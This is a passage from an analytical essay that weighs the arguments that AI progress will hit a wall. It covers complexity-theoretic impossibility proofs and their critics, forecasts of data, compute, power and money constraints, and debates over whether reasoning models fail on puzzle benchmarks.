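In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects that D changes meaning partway through the proof. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce Ingenia's problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the reduction, D is any distribution from which a program can draw examples in polynomial time. Step 2 therefore gives M data that have nothing to do with people. Van Rooij and colleagues call Perfect-vs-Chance "somewhat unnatural" and see no special connection between it and human cognition. A method that learns well from human behaviour might fail completely on such data. Step 4 would then answer that no perfect program exists even when one does, so the procedure would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction.

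The theorem could instead be read as being about arbitrary distributions. The proof then works, but it shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) traces the point to Leslie Valiant, who observed in 1984 that it follows from the assumptions behind cryptography. A pseudorandom function is quick to compute, but no fast program can tell its outputs from random ones, so none can learn to predict them, however many examples it sees. A machine that could learn from any data could break codes built on such functions, which human-level ability plainly doesn't require.

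Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that a neural network learned to classify well in 2012. The mathematics stays the same, but the proof then implies that nobody can train a network to do what that network did. It would also rule out learning to sort pictures into bright and dark ones, which is trivial to learn. So either the formal problem doesn't capture what people mean by an intractable task, or the proof has a flaw.

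The underlying difficulty is that intractability describes the worst cases of a problem. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. It is NP-hard in general but easy if no clause has more than two variables. We therefore can't infer that a particular formula is hard from the hardness of the general problem. Similarly, human behaviour might be one of the hard distributions or one of the easy ones, and Guerzhoy does not claim to know which.

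This also undermines the argument that idealised conditions make the result conservative. Perfect data made Ingenia's task easier, but the requirement to succeed on every distribution made it harder, and nobody has shown that the task is still easier overall than the real one.

It isn't clear what an intractability proof for a single distribution would look like. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some algorithm produces human behaviour and that it may be fast. If it is, then a program that ignores the data and prints that algorithm is a very fast "learning method". Nobody knows how to write this program, but an intractability proof would have to show that no fast method exists, not just that nobody has found one.

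### Could the proof be repaired?

The obvious repair would be to prove the theorem for human behaviour specifically, but Guerzhoy sees barriers to any proof of this type.

A proof that AI will stop short needs a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has. Human behaviour is also highly structured; for example, people's sentences mostly follow a grammar, and their chess moves follow the rules of chess. Any of this structure might make the behaviour easier to learn.

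The proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some patterns to others before it has seen any data. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists the "no free lunch" theorems among the basic limits on learning. These state that every learning method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems, though one method can be far better than another on a particular kind of problem. The design of the network that learned ImageNet suits natural images because it looks for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture. An impossibility proof would have to rule out a similarly lucky fit between some method and human behaviour. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site for language studies, reports a talk in which van Rooij presented the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models", and an inductive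 bias is an assumption of that kind.

A defender might instead look for a part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as a cipher. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that a person with pen and paper can in principle compute anything a computer can, so some human behaviour consists of running algorithms whose outputs nobody could predict from examples. Guerzhoy answers that the learning problem may become much easier if the data include the written working. Without it, the problem is artificial, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key, which no one can learn to do and no one takes as a sign of low intelligence. A system can also learn to follow instructions, as a clerk does, instead of learning each algorithm from its outputs.

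*Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper by van Rooij and Guest, presents the theorem as established and says that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI by machine learning. It does not discuss Guerzhoy's objection. The closest thing to an answer is a point that Guerzhoy attributes to the 2024 paper and to van Rooij's social media posts, that D is not wholly arbitrary because a program must be able to sample from it quickly. Guerzhoy responds that this condition still allows distributions of gibberish that no human would produce. As things stand, the objection seems decisive against the claim of a proof. It leaves open whether human behaviour is learnable, and Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable.

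### Perceptrons

Misunderstandings of what a theorem proves have caused trouble in AI before. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a simple neural network. Its most basic form multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold t. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) is a mathematical study of what such devices cannot do.

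A standard example is "exclusive or", which should output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With weights w1 and w2, the perceptron has to meet four conditions:

- inputs 0 and 0 give 0, so t is at least 0
- inputs 1 and 0 give 1, so w1 is greater than t
- inputs 0 and 1 give 1, so w2 is greater than t
- inputs 1 and 1 give 0, so w1 + w2 is at most t

Together, the middle two conditions make w1 + w2 greater than 2t, and 2t is at least t because t is not negative. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works, and no amount of training data could change that. Minsky and Papert proved much more general results. For example, a perceptron whose detectors each take input from only a limited number of points cannot determine in general whether a figure is all in one piece.

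The theorems are correct, but they are about networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. A network with a second layer can compute "exclusive or". One unit detects that at least one input is 1, another detects that both are, and the output unit fires if the first is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert knew that larger networks could do more, but wrote that they expected the extension to many layers to be "sterile". They called this an intuitive judgement and invited others to test it.

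Many readers took the judgement and the theorems as a verdict on neural networks in general. Research on them shrank during the 1970s, and histories of the field often partly blame the book, although early perceptrons had also disappointed their sponsors. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a practical way to train networks with several layers, and today's language models descend from that work. Guerzhoy describes the proven part as a claim about what one layer can represent. Extending it to deeper networks of any practical size makes it a claim about intractability, which the book did not prove.

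### What transformers can compute

Theorems about today's architecture have a similar but much shorter history. Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that process all the tokens of a text in parallel through a fixed number of layers. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a limit on what a transformer can compute if it must answer without first writing out intermediate steps. If the precision of its arithmetic grows only slowly (logarithmically) with the length of the input, everything it can compute falls within a class called TC⁰.

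This class contains the problems that a certain kind of circuit can solve. The circuit's depth stays fixed however long the input is, as does the number of layers in a transformer. Its number of gates grows polynomially with the input, and the gates can take a majority vote among any number of signals. Such circuits are weak at tasks in which each step depends on the one before. One example is working out the final order of five cups after a list of instructions for rearranging them. Most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved it, that no circuits of this kind can do this for lists of every length.

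A person could follow the list by noting the order of the cups after each instruction, and a language model can do the same. Every token it writes becomes part of the input for another pass through all its layers. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that a transformer which writes T intermediate steps can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal, in a paper the same year, worked out how the gain depends on the number of steps. If the number grows only logarithmically with the input, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the input, the model can handle problems like the one with the cups. If it can grow polynomially, transformers can solve exactly the problems that are solvable in polynomial time. (Some of these results require small changes to the standard design.)

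Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on rearrangement problems and other tasks that are hard to compute in parallel. The models did far better when they wrote out the steps. The 2023 theorem is still true, but it does not apply to OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in 2024.

The positive results are also limited, because they show that suitable parameters exist but not that training will find them. They therefore address the claim that models can't represent reasoning, but not the claim that models can't learn it. The theorem about TC⁰ also doesn't explain every failure of models that answer at once. Sinha and colleagues found that even the largest models could not reliably add more than about six numbers without written reasoning. Circuits in TC⁰ can add long lists of numbers, so something else must cause this failure, perhaps what those models had learned.

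### Proofs about hallucination

A language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible falsehood. Two groups have proved theorems about hallucination, and news reports and sceptics sometimes cite both groups' results as proof that language models will always hallucinate.

"Hallucination Is Inevitable", a 2024 paper by Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli, treats a language model as a computable function from questions to answers and the truth as another such function. Any difference between the two counts as a hallucination. The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century. It takes a class of models that a computer can enumerate, numbers them M1, M2, M3 and so on, and numbers all possible questions too. It then defines a truth function whose answer to question 1 differs from M1's, whose answer to question 2 differs from both M1's and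 M2's, and so on. Measured against this function, every model on the list gets infinitely many questions wrong.

The argument is valid, but it uses a truth function constructed solely to disagree with the models. It proves that no model is right under every computable version of the truth. It does not give an error rate for questions about chemistry or tax law, and is compatible with a rate of one in a billion, or even zero, on those questions. Brcic and Yampolskiy similarly conclude that impossibility results based on the limits of deduction rule out only a guarantee of 100% security. They also found that some theorems in their survey were too specific or had implicit assumptions that limit their use.

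Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech did derive an error rate, in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025). Their theorem is about base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Suppose that a test mixes valid statements and plausible errors in equal parts and that one uses the base model's own probabilities to tell them apart. The rate at which the model generates errors is then at least

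2 × (its error rate on the test) − (two correction terms)

The corrections are small if plausible errors far outnumber valid answers and the model is well calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often things occur in the training text.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays, the bound depends on how many appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays there do, a base model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. The reasoning comes from a statistical method of Turing's. When many facts in a sample appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all, and a model can only guess at those.

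The bound applies to models that answer even when they don't know. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Such a program would be useless for most purposes because it would leave so many questions unanswered. They attribute much of the persistence of hallucinations to tests that give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 25% chance of being right scores a quarter of a mark on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Developers can change the scoring and let the model look things up, so the theorem describes a drawback of one stage of training, not a barrier to further progress.

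### Three tests for an impossibility theorem

The cases so far suggest three questions to ask about any theorem that supposedly proves a wall:

- Does it cover the task that matters?
- Does it cover systems with tools, memory and room to write out their work?
- Would it also rule out humans?

| Theorem | The task that matters? | Tools and memory? | Humans ruled out too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel's, as Penrose uses it | No, only proof without error | Yes, if the tools are programs | Yes, unless human thought is not computable |
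| The learning theorem of van Rooij and colleagues | Not shown, since it covers arbitrary data | Yes | Yes, if it applied to human behaviour, because children learn it |
| Minsky and Papert on perceptrons | Yes, for some simple tasks | No, nor networks with more layers | No |
| Merrill and Sabharwal on transformers that answer at once | Partly, since it covers long chains of steps | No | Many people would also need pen and paper |
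| Xu and colleagues on hallucination | No, only a truth function built to defeat the models | Yes, if the tools are programs | Yes, if human thought is computable |
| Kalai and colleagues on base models | Partly, since it covers recall of facts without a pattern | No, nor models that can decline to answer | Yes, for anyone who has to guess |

Even an unconditional proof that a problem is intractable does not necessarily prevent AI from doing the task that matters. In 1983 J. M. Robson proved, without relying on any unproven assumption, that working out the winner from a position in the game of Go, on boards of every size and under Japanese rules, takes exponential time. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo only had to choose better moves than Lee on one size of board, which did not require perfect play.

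A proof that AI will stop below human level has to identify a limit that holds for machines but that people can exceed. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson discusses whether any mathematical task is easy for people and hard for computers. Factoring large numbers doesn't qualify, because it is hard for both and computers are better at it. He stresses that the problems complexity theorists call intractable are generally thought to be at least as hard for humans as for machines. A theorem about such problems may set a limit for every kind of intelligence, and AI progress on them could well end there, but it can't show that machines will stop short of humans.

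Guerzhoy applies this argument to evolution. If the world is purely physical, a physical process on Earth produced creatures that use language. Anyone who holds that producing such creatures is intractable must therefore accept either that NP problems have fast solutions or that something exponentially unlikely happened here. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt the standard assumption that NP problems lack fast solutions than to believe in the coincidence. A simpler explanation is that producing language users was never one of the hard cases. His argument also assumes that computers can efficiently imitate the physics involved, and it offers developers only modest reassurance. Evolution took about four billion years on a whole planet, so a process can be mathematically tractable and still be far beyond any company's budget.

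## Do shortages of data, computing power, electricity and money amount to a wall?

A company's budget is easier to measure than the difficulty of learning human behaviour, so many predictions of a wall rest on resources and need no theorem. People often read the AI100 panel's remark about data and compute constraints in this way. A resource argument starts with an estimate of the stock S of something that training uses up. The next step is to estimate how much of it the largest training run uses today, U, and the factor g by which that use grows each year. Use then reaches the stock after t years, where

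t = ln(S/U) / ln(g)

Suppose the largest training run uses 30 trillion tokens of text, the stock is 300 trillion, and use grows 2.7-fold a year. The crossing date is then 2.3 years away. A stock ten times larger would delay it by only another 2.3 years. The date is more sensitive to the growth rate, since slowing growth to 1.6-fold a year would put the crossing 4.9 years away even with the original stock. The formula gives only the date by which developers must change how they use the resource and doesn't predict what happens to AI progress after that.

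### How much text is left?

The best-known forecast of this kind is *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022). Its 2024 revision estimated that developers would be training models on roughly all public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. This could happen slightly earlier if they "overtrain", which means using more text than is efficient for a model's size so that the finished model is smaller and cheaper to run. The original version predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026, but researchers later found that carefully filtered web pages could replace much of what it had counted as high-quality.

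Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, estimates the stock of public text at between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens. With training sets growing 2.7-fold a year, it estimates that this text could plausibly run out before 2027. Outsiders can't check whether this has happened, because the largest developers keep the size of their training sets secret. According to Stanford HAI, leading researchers have said publicly that high-quality human text has already run out, which they call "peak data".

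Images and video could add to the supply of training data. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, estimates that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, that comes to about 400 trillion tokens, comparable to the amount of text. However, the figure of 22 tokens is a guess, and nobody knows how much a model learns about law or chemistry from video.

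### Can models write their own training data?

Developers can also use one model to write text for training another. This risks model collapse, in which each generation of models loses some of the original data's rarer content until the output becomes narrow and repetitive. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) proposes to avoid this by training the model that writes the text to stay faithful to existing documents.

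Stanford HAI's 2026 report finds no definitive evidence that synthetic data (data that AI systems generate) can make up for a shortage of real data in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Mixing synthetic and real data can make training five to ten times faster, but the resulting models were no better than those trained on real data alone. The evidence for synthetic data is better in post-training, the later stages in which developers refine the model. Stanford HAI also cites an analysis by the firm Graphite, which found that AI had generated more than half of newly published online content since January 2025.

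A more encouraging experiment comes from Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (October 2026), who used only 5 billion tokens of web text in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. When they trained a model with 3 billion parameters on this text repeatedly, its predictions got worse after three passes. On a small scale, this is a wall in the strict sense, since more computation made the results worse. They then trained a second model of the same size on the same text and had it rewrite the documents as tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, or mathematical explanations. At every model size they tried, training on a mixture of originals and rewrites gave better predictions than the best run on the originals alone.

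The student models also outperformed the models that had written their training data. A rewrite can contain information the model hadn't already learned, because it draws on the source document as well as the model's knowledge. The experiment's weakness is its small scale. The team's largest run, in a separate test with plentiful text, used about 1/2,000 as much computation as GPT-4, and nobody has published a similar result for a leading model.

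Reinforcement learning needs much less human text, because the model writes its own attempts at problems and a program checks the answers. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, trained this way, generated trillions of tokens of text from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and solutions. The method works best in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Developers have no such program for checking a legal strategy or a novel, and using another model to judge them is less reliable.

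Synthetic data eases a shortage of text but requires more computation. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that generating an entire training set would roughly double the computation needed for a training run, though it called the estimate very speculative. Training computation has recently doubled every few months, so running out of human text would not be a serious obstacle if synthetic data works at scale.

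### Chips, electricity and time

The same 2024 analysis covers the other things a training run needs. It measures runs in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10^25 of them. The largest runs were growing about fourfold a year, and Epoch's researchers asked whether they could reach 2 × 10^29 by 2030, about 10,000 times GPT-4. For each resource, they estimated how large a run the supply would allow. (The H100 is a chip from the American company Nvidia that analysts use as a unit of computing power.)

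| Resource | Estimated supply by 2030 | Largest possible run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 to 45 gigawatts for one developer, across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | the equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens, including images and video | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Time | runs of up to nine months | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

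They concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible and that electricity would run short first, then chips. Even the lowest figure in the table is 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute. It is a tenth of the target, a gap that fourfold annual growth would close in less than two years.

The limit on time comes closest to a real barrier. Batches of training text must be processed one after another, and each must pass through the model's layers in order. More chips allow bigger batches, but beyond a certain size a bigger batch improves the model hardly any faster. A training run of fixed length therefore has a maximum size, however many chips a company buys. Epoch's researchers think developers could raise that maximum by connecting the chips differently or using fewer layers.

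Epoch AI based its electricity estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in 2024 on 16,000 H100s using 27 megawatts of power. On the same equipment, a run 5,000 times larger would need 135 gigawatts, more than a tenth of US generating capacity. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more efficient, a switch to numbers stored in fewer bits to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the demand to about 6 gigawatts. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI later projected about 10 gigawatts and conceded that runs beyond a few gigawatts may be logistically impossible by 2030.

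So far the growth has continued. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November) reports that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. Builders can complete a one-gigawatt data centre in about two years. Stanford HAI estimates that by the end of 2025 the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, close to the peak demand of New York state.

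The supply of AI chips is already growing more slowly, though. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training runs can outgrow the supply only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch's *AI in 2030* put the share of a single leading run at about 2.5% of installed capacity. If runs keep growing fivefold a year and capacity 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year and reaches 100% in a little over five years. No developer will get every chip in the world, so the growth of training runs must slow before then. Even at 2.5-fold a year, they would become almost 100 times larger in five years.

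Developers can't make up the difference by training for longer, for a reason that has nothing to do with scarcity. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date and starts training T years before it. A longer run does more arithmetic, but it commits the company to older chips and methods. If these improve by a factor g each year, the value of the run is proportional to T/g^T, which is greatest when

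T = 1/ln(g)

Epoch AI estimates that methods improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35-fold, so g is about 4 and the best length for a training run is 8.6 months. Training times have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach that length around May 2027 if the trend continued. They may have stopped growing already, since *AI in 2030* mentions reports that leading runs have settled at about two months. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. If runs stopped getting longer, computation would grow more slowly unless developers added chips faster.

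Some pessimists expect these limits to take effect together. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that training computation will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, at about the time natural text runs out. It suggests that crucial thresholds could take decades to reach if training for reasoning mainly brings out abilities that a model already has. This conclusion depends on that condition being true and on the thresholds requiring more computing power than this decade can deliver.

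### Money

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on computation in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*.

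The cost of training the largest models grows about 3.5-fold a year. If a run costs $500 million today, a run six years from now would cost more than $900 billion at that rate. This trend can't last, and money may be the resource with the most obvious limit.

The money available for AI depends on what investors expect the models to earn, so a disappointing generation of models could shrink it within a month. A shortage of money could therefore result from a stall in AI progress as easily as cause one. It could also happen while the models are still improving, if customers don't find the improvements worth paying for.

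### A rising price

The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, can be used to estimate how slower growth in resources would affect progress. Halving the model-size term, A/N^a, takes 2^(1/a) times as many parameters, or about 7.7 times when a is 0.34. Halving the data term, B/D^b, takes 2^(1/b) times as much text, or about 12 times when b is 0.28. Computation grows with the product of parameters and text, so halving both terms takes about 90 times as much. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated the constants in 2024 and got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which reduce the increase to about 50-fold.

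Each further halving requires another 90-fold increase in computation, which is large but always finite. If computation grows fivefold a year, that increase takes 2.8 years, compared with 4.9 years if it grows 2.5-fold a year.

The formula does imply a floor if one of the inputs stops growing. With Hoffmann's constants and 300 trillion tokens of text, the loss can't fall below about 1.73, however large the model. With unlimited text the floor would be E, or 1.69, so running out of text would raise the floor by only about 0.04. A pessimist could reply that more text could never lower it by more than that either. Both readings extend the formula far beyond the models that Hoffmann's team used to fit it. E also depends on the text, and Roberts and colleagues replaced it with a quantity that changes with the share of rewrites in the training data.

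A difference of 0.04 is also hard to interpret, because L is an average over all the tokens in a text, and most of them are easy or unimportant. The loss on a single token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If one token in a thousand is the decisive step in an argument, and a better model raises its probability from 5% to 37%, the loss on that token falls from 3 to 1, but the average falls by only 0.002. Slightly better guesses about punctuation throughout the text could lower the average by the same amount.

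Roberts and colleagues have some evidence that the best training data for overall prediction can differ from the best data for particular skills. In their largest runs, the best mixture for predicting general web text was 32% rewrites, while their fitted formula put the best share for mathematics and code at 100%. Someone choosing data for a programming assistant based only on the loss on general text would therefore have chosen the wrong mixture.

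### Ord on the cost of reinforcement learning

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord tried to estimate from OpenAI's charts how much computation reinforcement learning (RL) needs. One chart shows the scores of o1, the company's first reasoning model, on a mathematics competition for American school pupils. Its score rose from about 20% to 80% when it used 100 times more computation while answering, but only from about 33% to 66% when OpenAI used 100 times more computation for RL. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL computation. A later chart for o3, o1's successor, is consistent with this, as the score rose from 26% to 88% with a 10,000-fold increase.

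Ord then asked how much more computation it would take to match a step such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each such step took about 100 times more computation for pre-training. Published estimates suggest that a model would need about 1,000 times more computation while answering to get the same benefit. RL needs twice as many powers of ten, so it would take about a million times more.

Early increases in RL were cheap because developers started from almost nothing. If RL is 1% of the cost of pre-training, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total. But xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, seems to have used as much computation for RL as for pre-training. Another tenfold increase would then multiply the cost of the run by 5.5, and each one after that would multiply it by nearly ten. Ord calculates that for a millionfold increase, xAI would have to replace each of the 200,000 chips in its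 data centre with five data centres of the same size, and the run would use five years of the world's electricity. He calls this infeasible and concludes that most further gains will have to come from letting models reason for longer, which adds to the cost of every use.

The calculation is a good reason to doubt that developers can repeat the gains of 2024 and 2025 by the same means, but its inputs are rough. Ord read the slopes off a few charts from one company, which had removed the numbers from the first chart's computation axis. He also had to convert between three kinds of computation, and an error in either conversion changes the number of zeros in the answer. If RL needed 1.5 times as many powers of ten of computation as answering does, instead of twice as many, the millionfold increase would be about 30,000-fold. The slopes also describe the training methods of that period.

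*AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Ord's estimate to support a much stronger claim, that AGI has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving before the end of 2032. Its first reason is that scaling RL by another millionfold is "physically impossible". The post adds that the gain would be so modest that users might not notice it, although Ord's figure was for a gain as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In the comments, the author says the same increase would be needed to get from Grok 4 to Grok 5. But Ord estimates that each successive OpenAI model used about ten times as much RL as the one before, so a single new version would need far less than a millionfold increase.

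A commenter who had taken part in a forecasting survey on AI objected that companies could clearly still scale, since they were building the data centres. The commenter added that nobody has calculated how much computation AGI needs, so nobody can say it exceeds a physical limit, and that better algorithms could keep progress going after scaling ends. The author replied more narrowly that, if Ord was right, an increase of that size would almost certainly not happen before the end of 2030. That is a reasonable forecast about scaling, but it supports the odds on AGI only if AGI requires that much scaling.

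AI progress did not stall the following year. Epoch AI's dashboard of November 2026 shows the best score on its capabilities index still rising by 14 points a year, as it has since the first reasoning models. Running the models has also become cheaper than Ord's conclusion might suggest. Epoch found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power behind it grew 2.6-fold.

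### Dettmers, Fu and the limits of chips

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in a December 2025 blog post, "Why AGI Will Not Happen", that scaling had only one or two more years because steady progress in AI takes exponentially growing resources and hardware gains are running out. A chip has to move data between its memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic, and moving data farther takes more time and energy. Dettmers argued that the performance of graphics processors for their price had peaked around 2018. He attributed later gains to changes that designers can make only once, such as special circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory and shorter numbers. A designer can go from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then to 4-bit ones, for example, but few bits are then left to remove.

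Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, answered the same month in "Yes, AGI Can Happen". He pointed out that some recent training runs had used only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could perform, so better software could get more from the same hardware. He also said that today's models don't yet reflect the latest hardware, because companies trained them on chips installed a year or more earlier, and that larger clusters of newer chips were on the way.

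Epoch's price data support parts of both accounts. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown 49% a year since 2023, which is hard to reconcile with a peak in 2018. But it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the gains come in jumps, as Dettmers's account would suggest. *AI in 2030* cites a theoretical analysis that leaves room for at least another 50-fold improvement in AI hardware, which would take almost ten years at 49% a year. Using the arithmetic capacity that Fu describes as unused would also be a one-off gain, because software can at most raise use from 20% to 100%, a factor of five.

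Dettmers is surely right that chips of the current kind have a limit. His date for it is doubtful, and will be easy to check by the end of 2027. Even if the date is right, companies could still buy more chips, though new chips would be no better than existing ones.

### How efficiency moves the crossing dates

All these forecasts are less certain because a given result takes less and less computation. Epoch estimates that methods improve threefold each year, which would let developers match this year's model next year with a third of the computation. The estimate has a wide range of uncertainty, from twofold to sixfold.

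Multiplying the growth in computation by the growth in efficiency gives the growth in "effective" computation. If computation grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective computation grows 15-fold. If limited chip supply cut the growth in computation to 2.5-fold, effective computation would still grow 7.5-fold a year, and a thousandfold increase would take 3.4 years instead of 2.6. At that slower growth in computation, the increase would take 4.3 years with efficiency growth at the bottom of Epoch's range and 2.6 years at the top. If companies bought no more chips, threefold yearly gains in efficiency would still produce the thousandfold increase in a little over six years.

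The same applies to text, although methods that save computation don't necessarily save data. If developers needed half as much text each year to get the same result, they could keep up the same rate of improvement by increasing their use of text 1.35-fold a year instead of 2.7-fold. In the example at the start of this section, the crossing date would then be 7.7 years away instead of 2.3. If they needed a third as much each year, the crossing would never happen.

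However, efficiency may not keep improving if computing power stops growing. Researchers need computing power to test new methods, and Epoch notes some evidence that they make their discoveries by working at larger scales. It may also take more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of improvement. A shortage of chips could therefore slow progress both directly and by preventing some of this research.

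### What would turn a shortage into a demonstration?

Demonstrating that a resource shortage limits AI requires two numbers: the most that developers could ever obtain, including substitutes, and the least needed for the ability in question, whatever the method. If the first is smaller than the second, nobody can build a system with that ability. Forecasters have worked hard on the first number, but their estimates remain imprecise. Epoch's highest figure for data would allow a training run about 3,000 times larger than its lowest.

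There is almost no evidence for the second number. Epoch AI admits it has little certainty about how much computation human-level AI would take. Researchers' existing formulas describe what current methods require, and those methods change every year.

Judging by the human brain, the minimum data and electricity needed for human-level ability could be low. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and a person has heard well under a billion words by adulthood, hundreds of thousands of times fewer than the 300 trillion tokens in the example above. Evolution may have supplied some of what a language model has to learn from text, and engineers may never find out how to replicate that. But anyone who wants to prove that human-level ability needs more data or electricity than the world can supply has to explain why people need so little.

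## Do tasks that models fail reveal a limit?

People learn from far less text than models do, and they still do many particular things better. Sceptics often treat such a task as evidence of a ceiling, reasoning from "models of this kind fail this task now" to "models of this kind cannot do it". But at least four things other than a real limit can cause a failure:

- Weak elicitation. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and computing budget that testers use to draw out what a model can do.
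- A faulty test, for example one with wrong answers in its key.
- Too little scale, as when GPT-2 failed at the simple sums that the larger GPT-3 could do.
- Missing training. The developer may never have given the model any practice at the task.

Researchers can check each of these by changing it and rerunning the test. If the failure goes away, it wasn't a limit. If it persists, the case for a limit gets stronger, though a change nobody has tried might still remove the failure.

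### Apple's puzzles

In the best-known recent case, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave models four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time. A program checked every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another using a third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves and eight take 255. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

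On the easiest puzzles, ordinary language models matched or beat reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped at medium difficulty. Beyond a certain point, which depended on the model and the puzzle, both kinds scored close to zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks but was failing by about eight.

Two findings suggested that this was more than a lack of practice. Near the point of collapse, the models began writing less reasoning, although they had most of their token budget left. When the team put a correct method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, they still failed at about the same point. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

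Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of its two main objections was that long solutions exceeded the Apple team's limit of 64,000 tokens. At about 10 tokens a move, the solution for 13 disks takes some 82,000. Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all of the programs were correct, though Lawsen admits running too few trials for firm statistics.

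The length limit can't explain a failure at eight disks, where the solution needs only about 2,500 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that models cut long answers short well before they reach the limit. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But in an appendix that answers critics, Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. A model that only stopped early would have produced a correct but incomplete list of moves.

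The other, more damaging objection was that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs were unsolvable, because the boat held only three people. The models had scored zero for failing to solve them. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those puzzles, but replied that the models were already failing with three pairs, when the solution takes 11 crossings.

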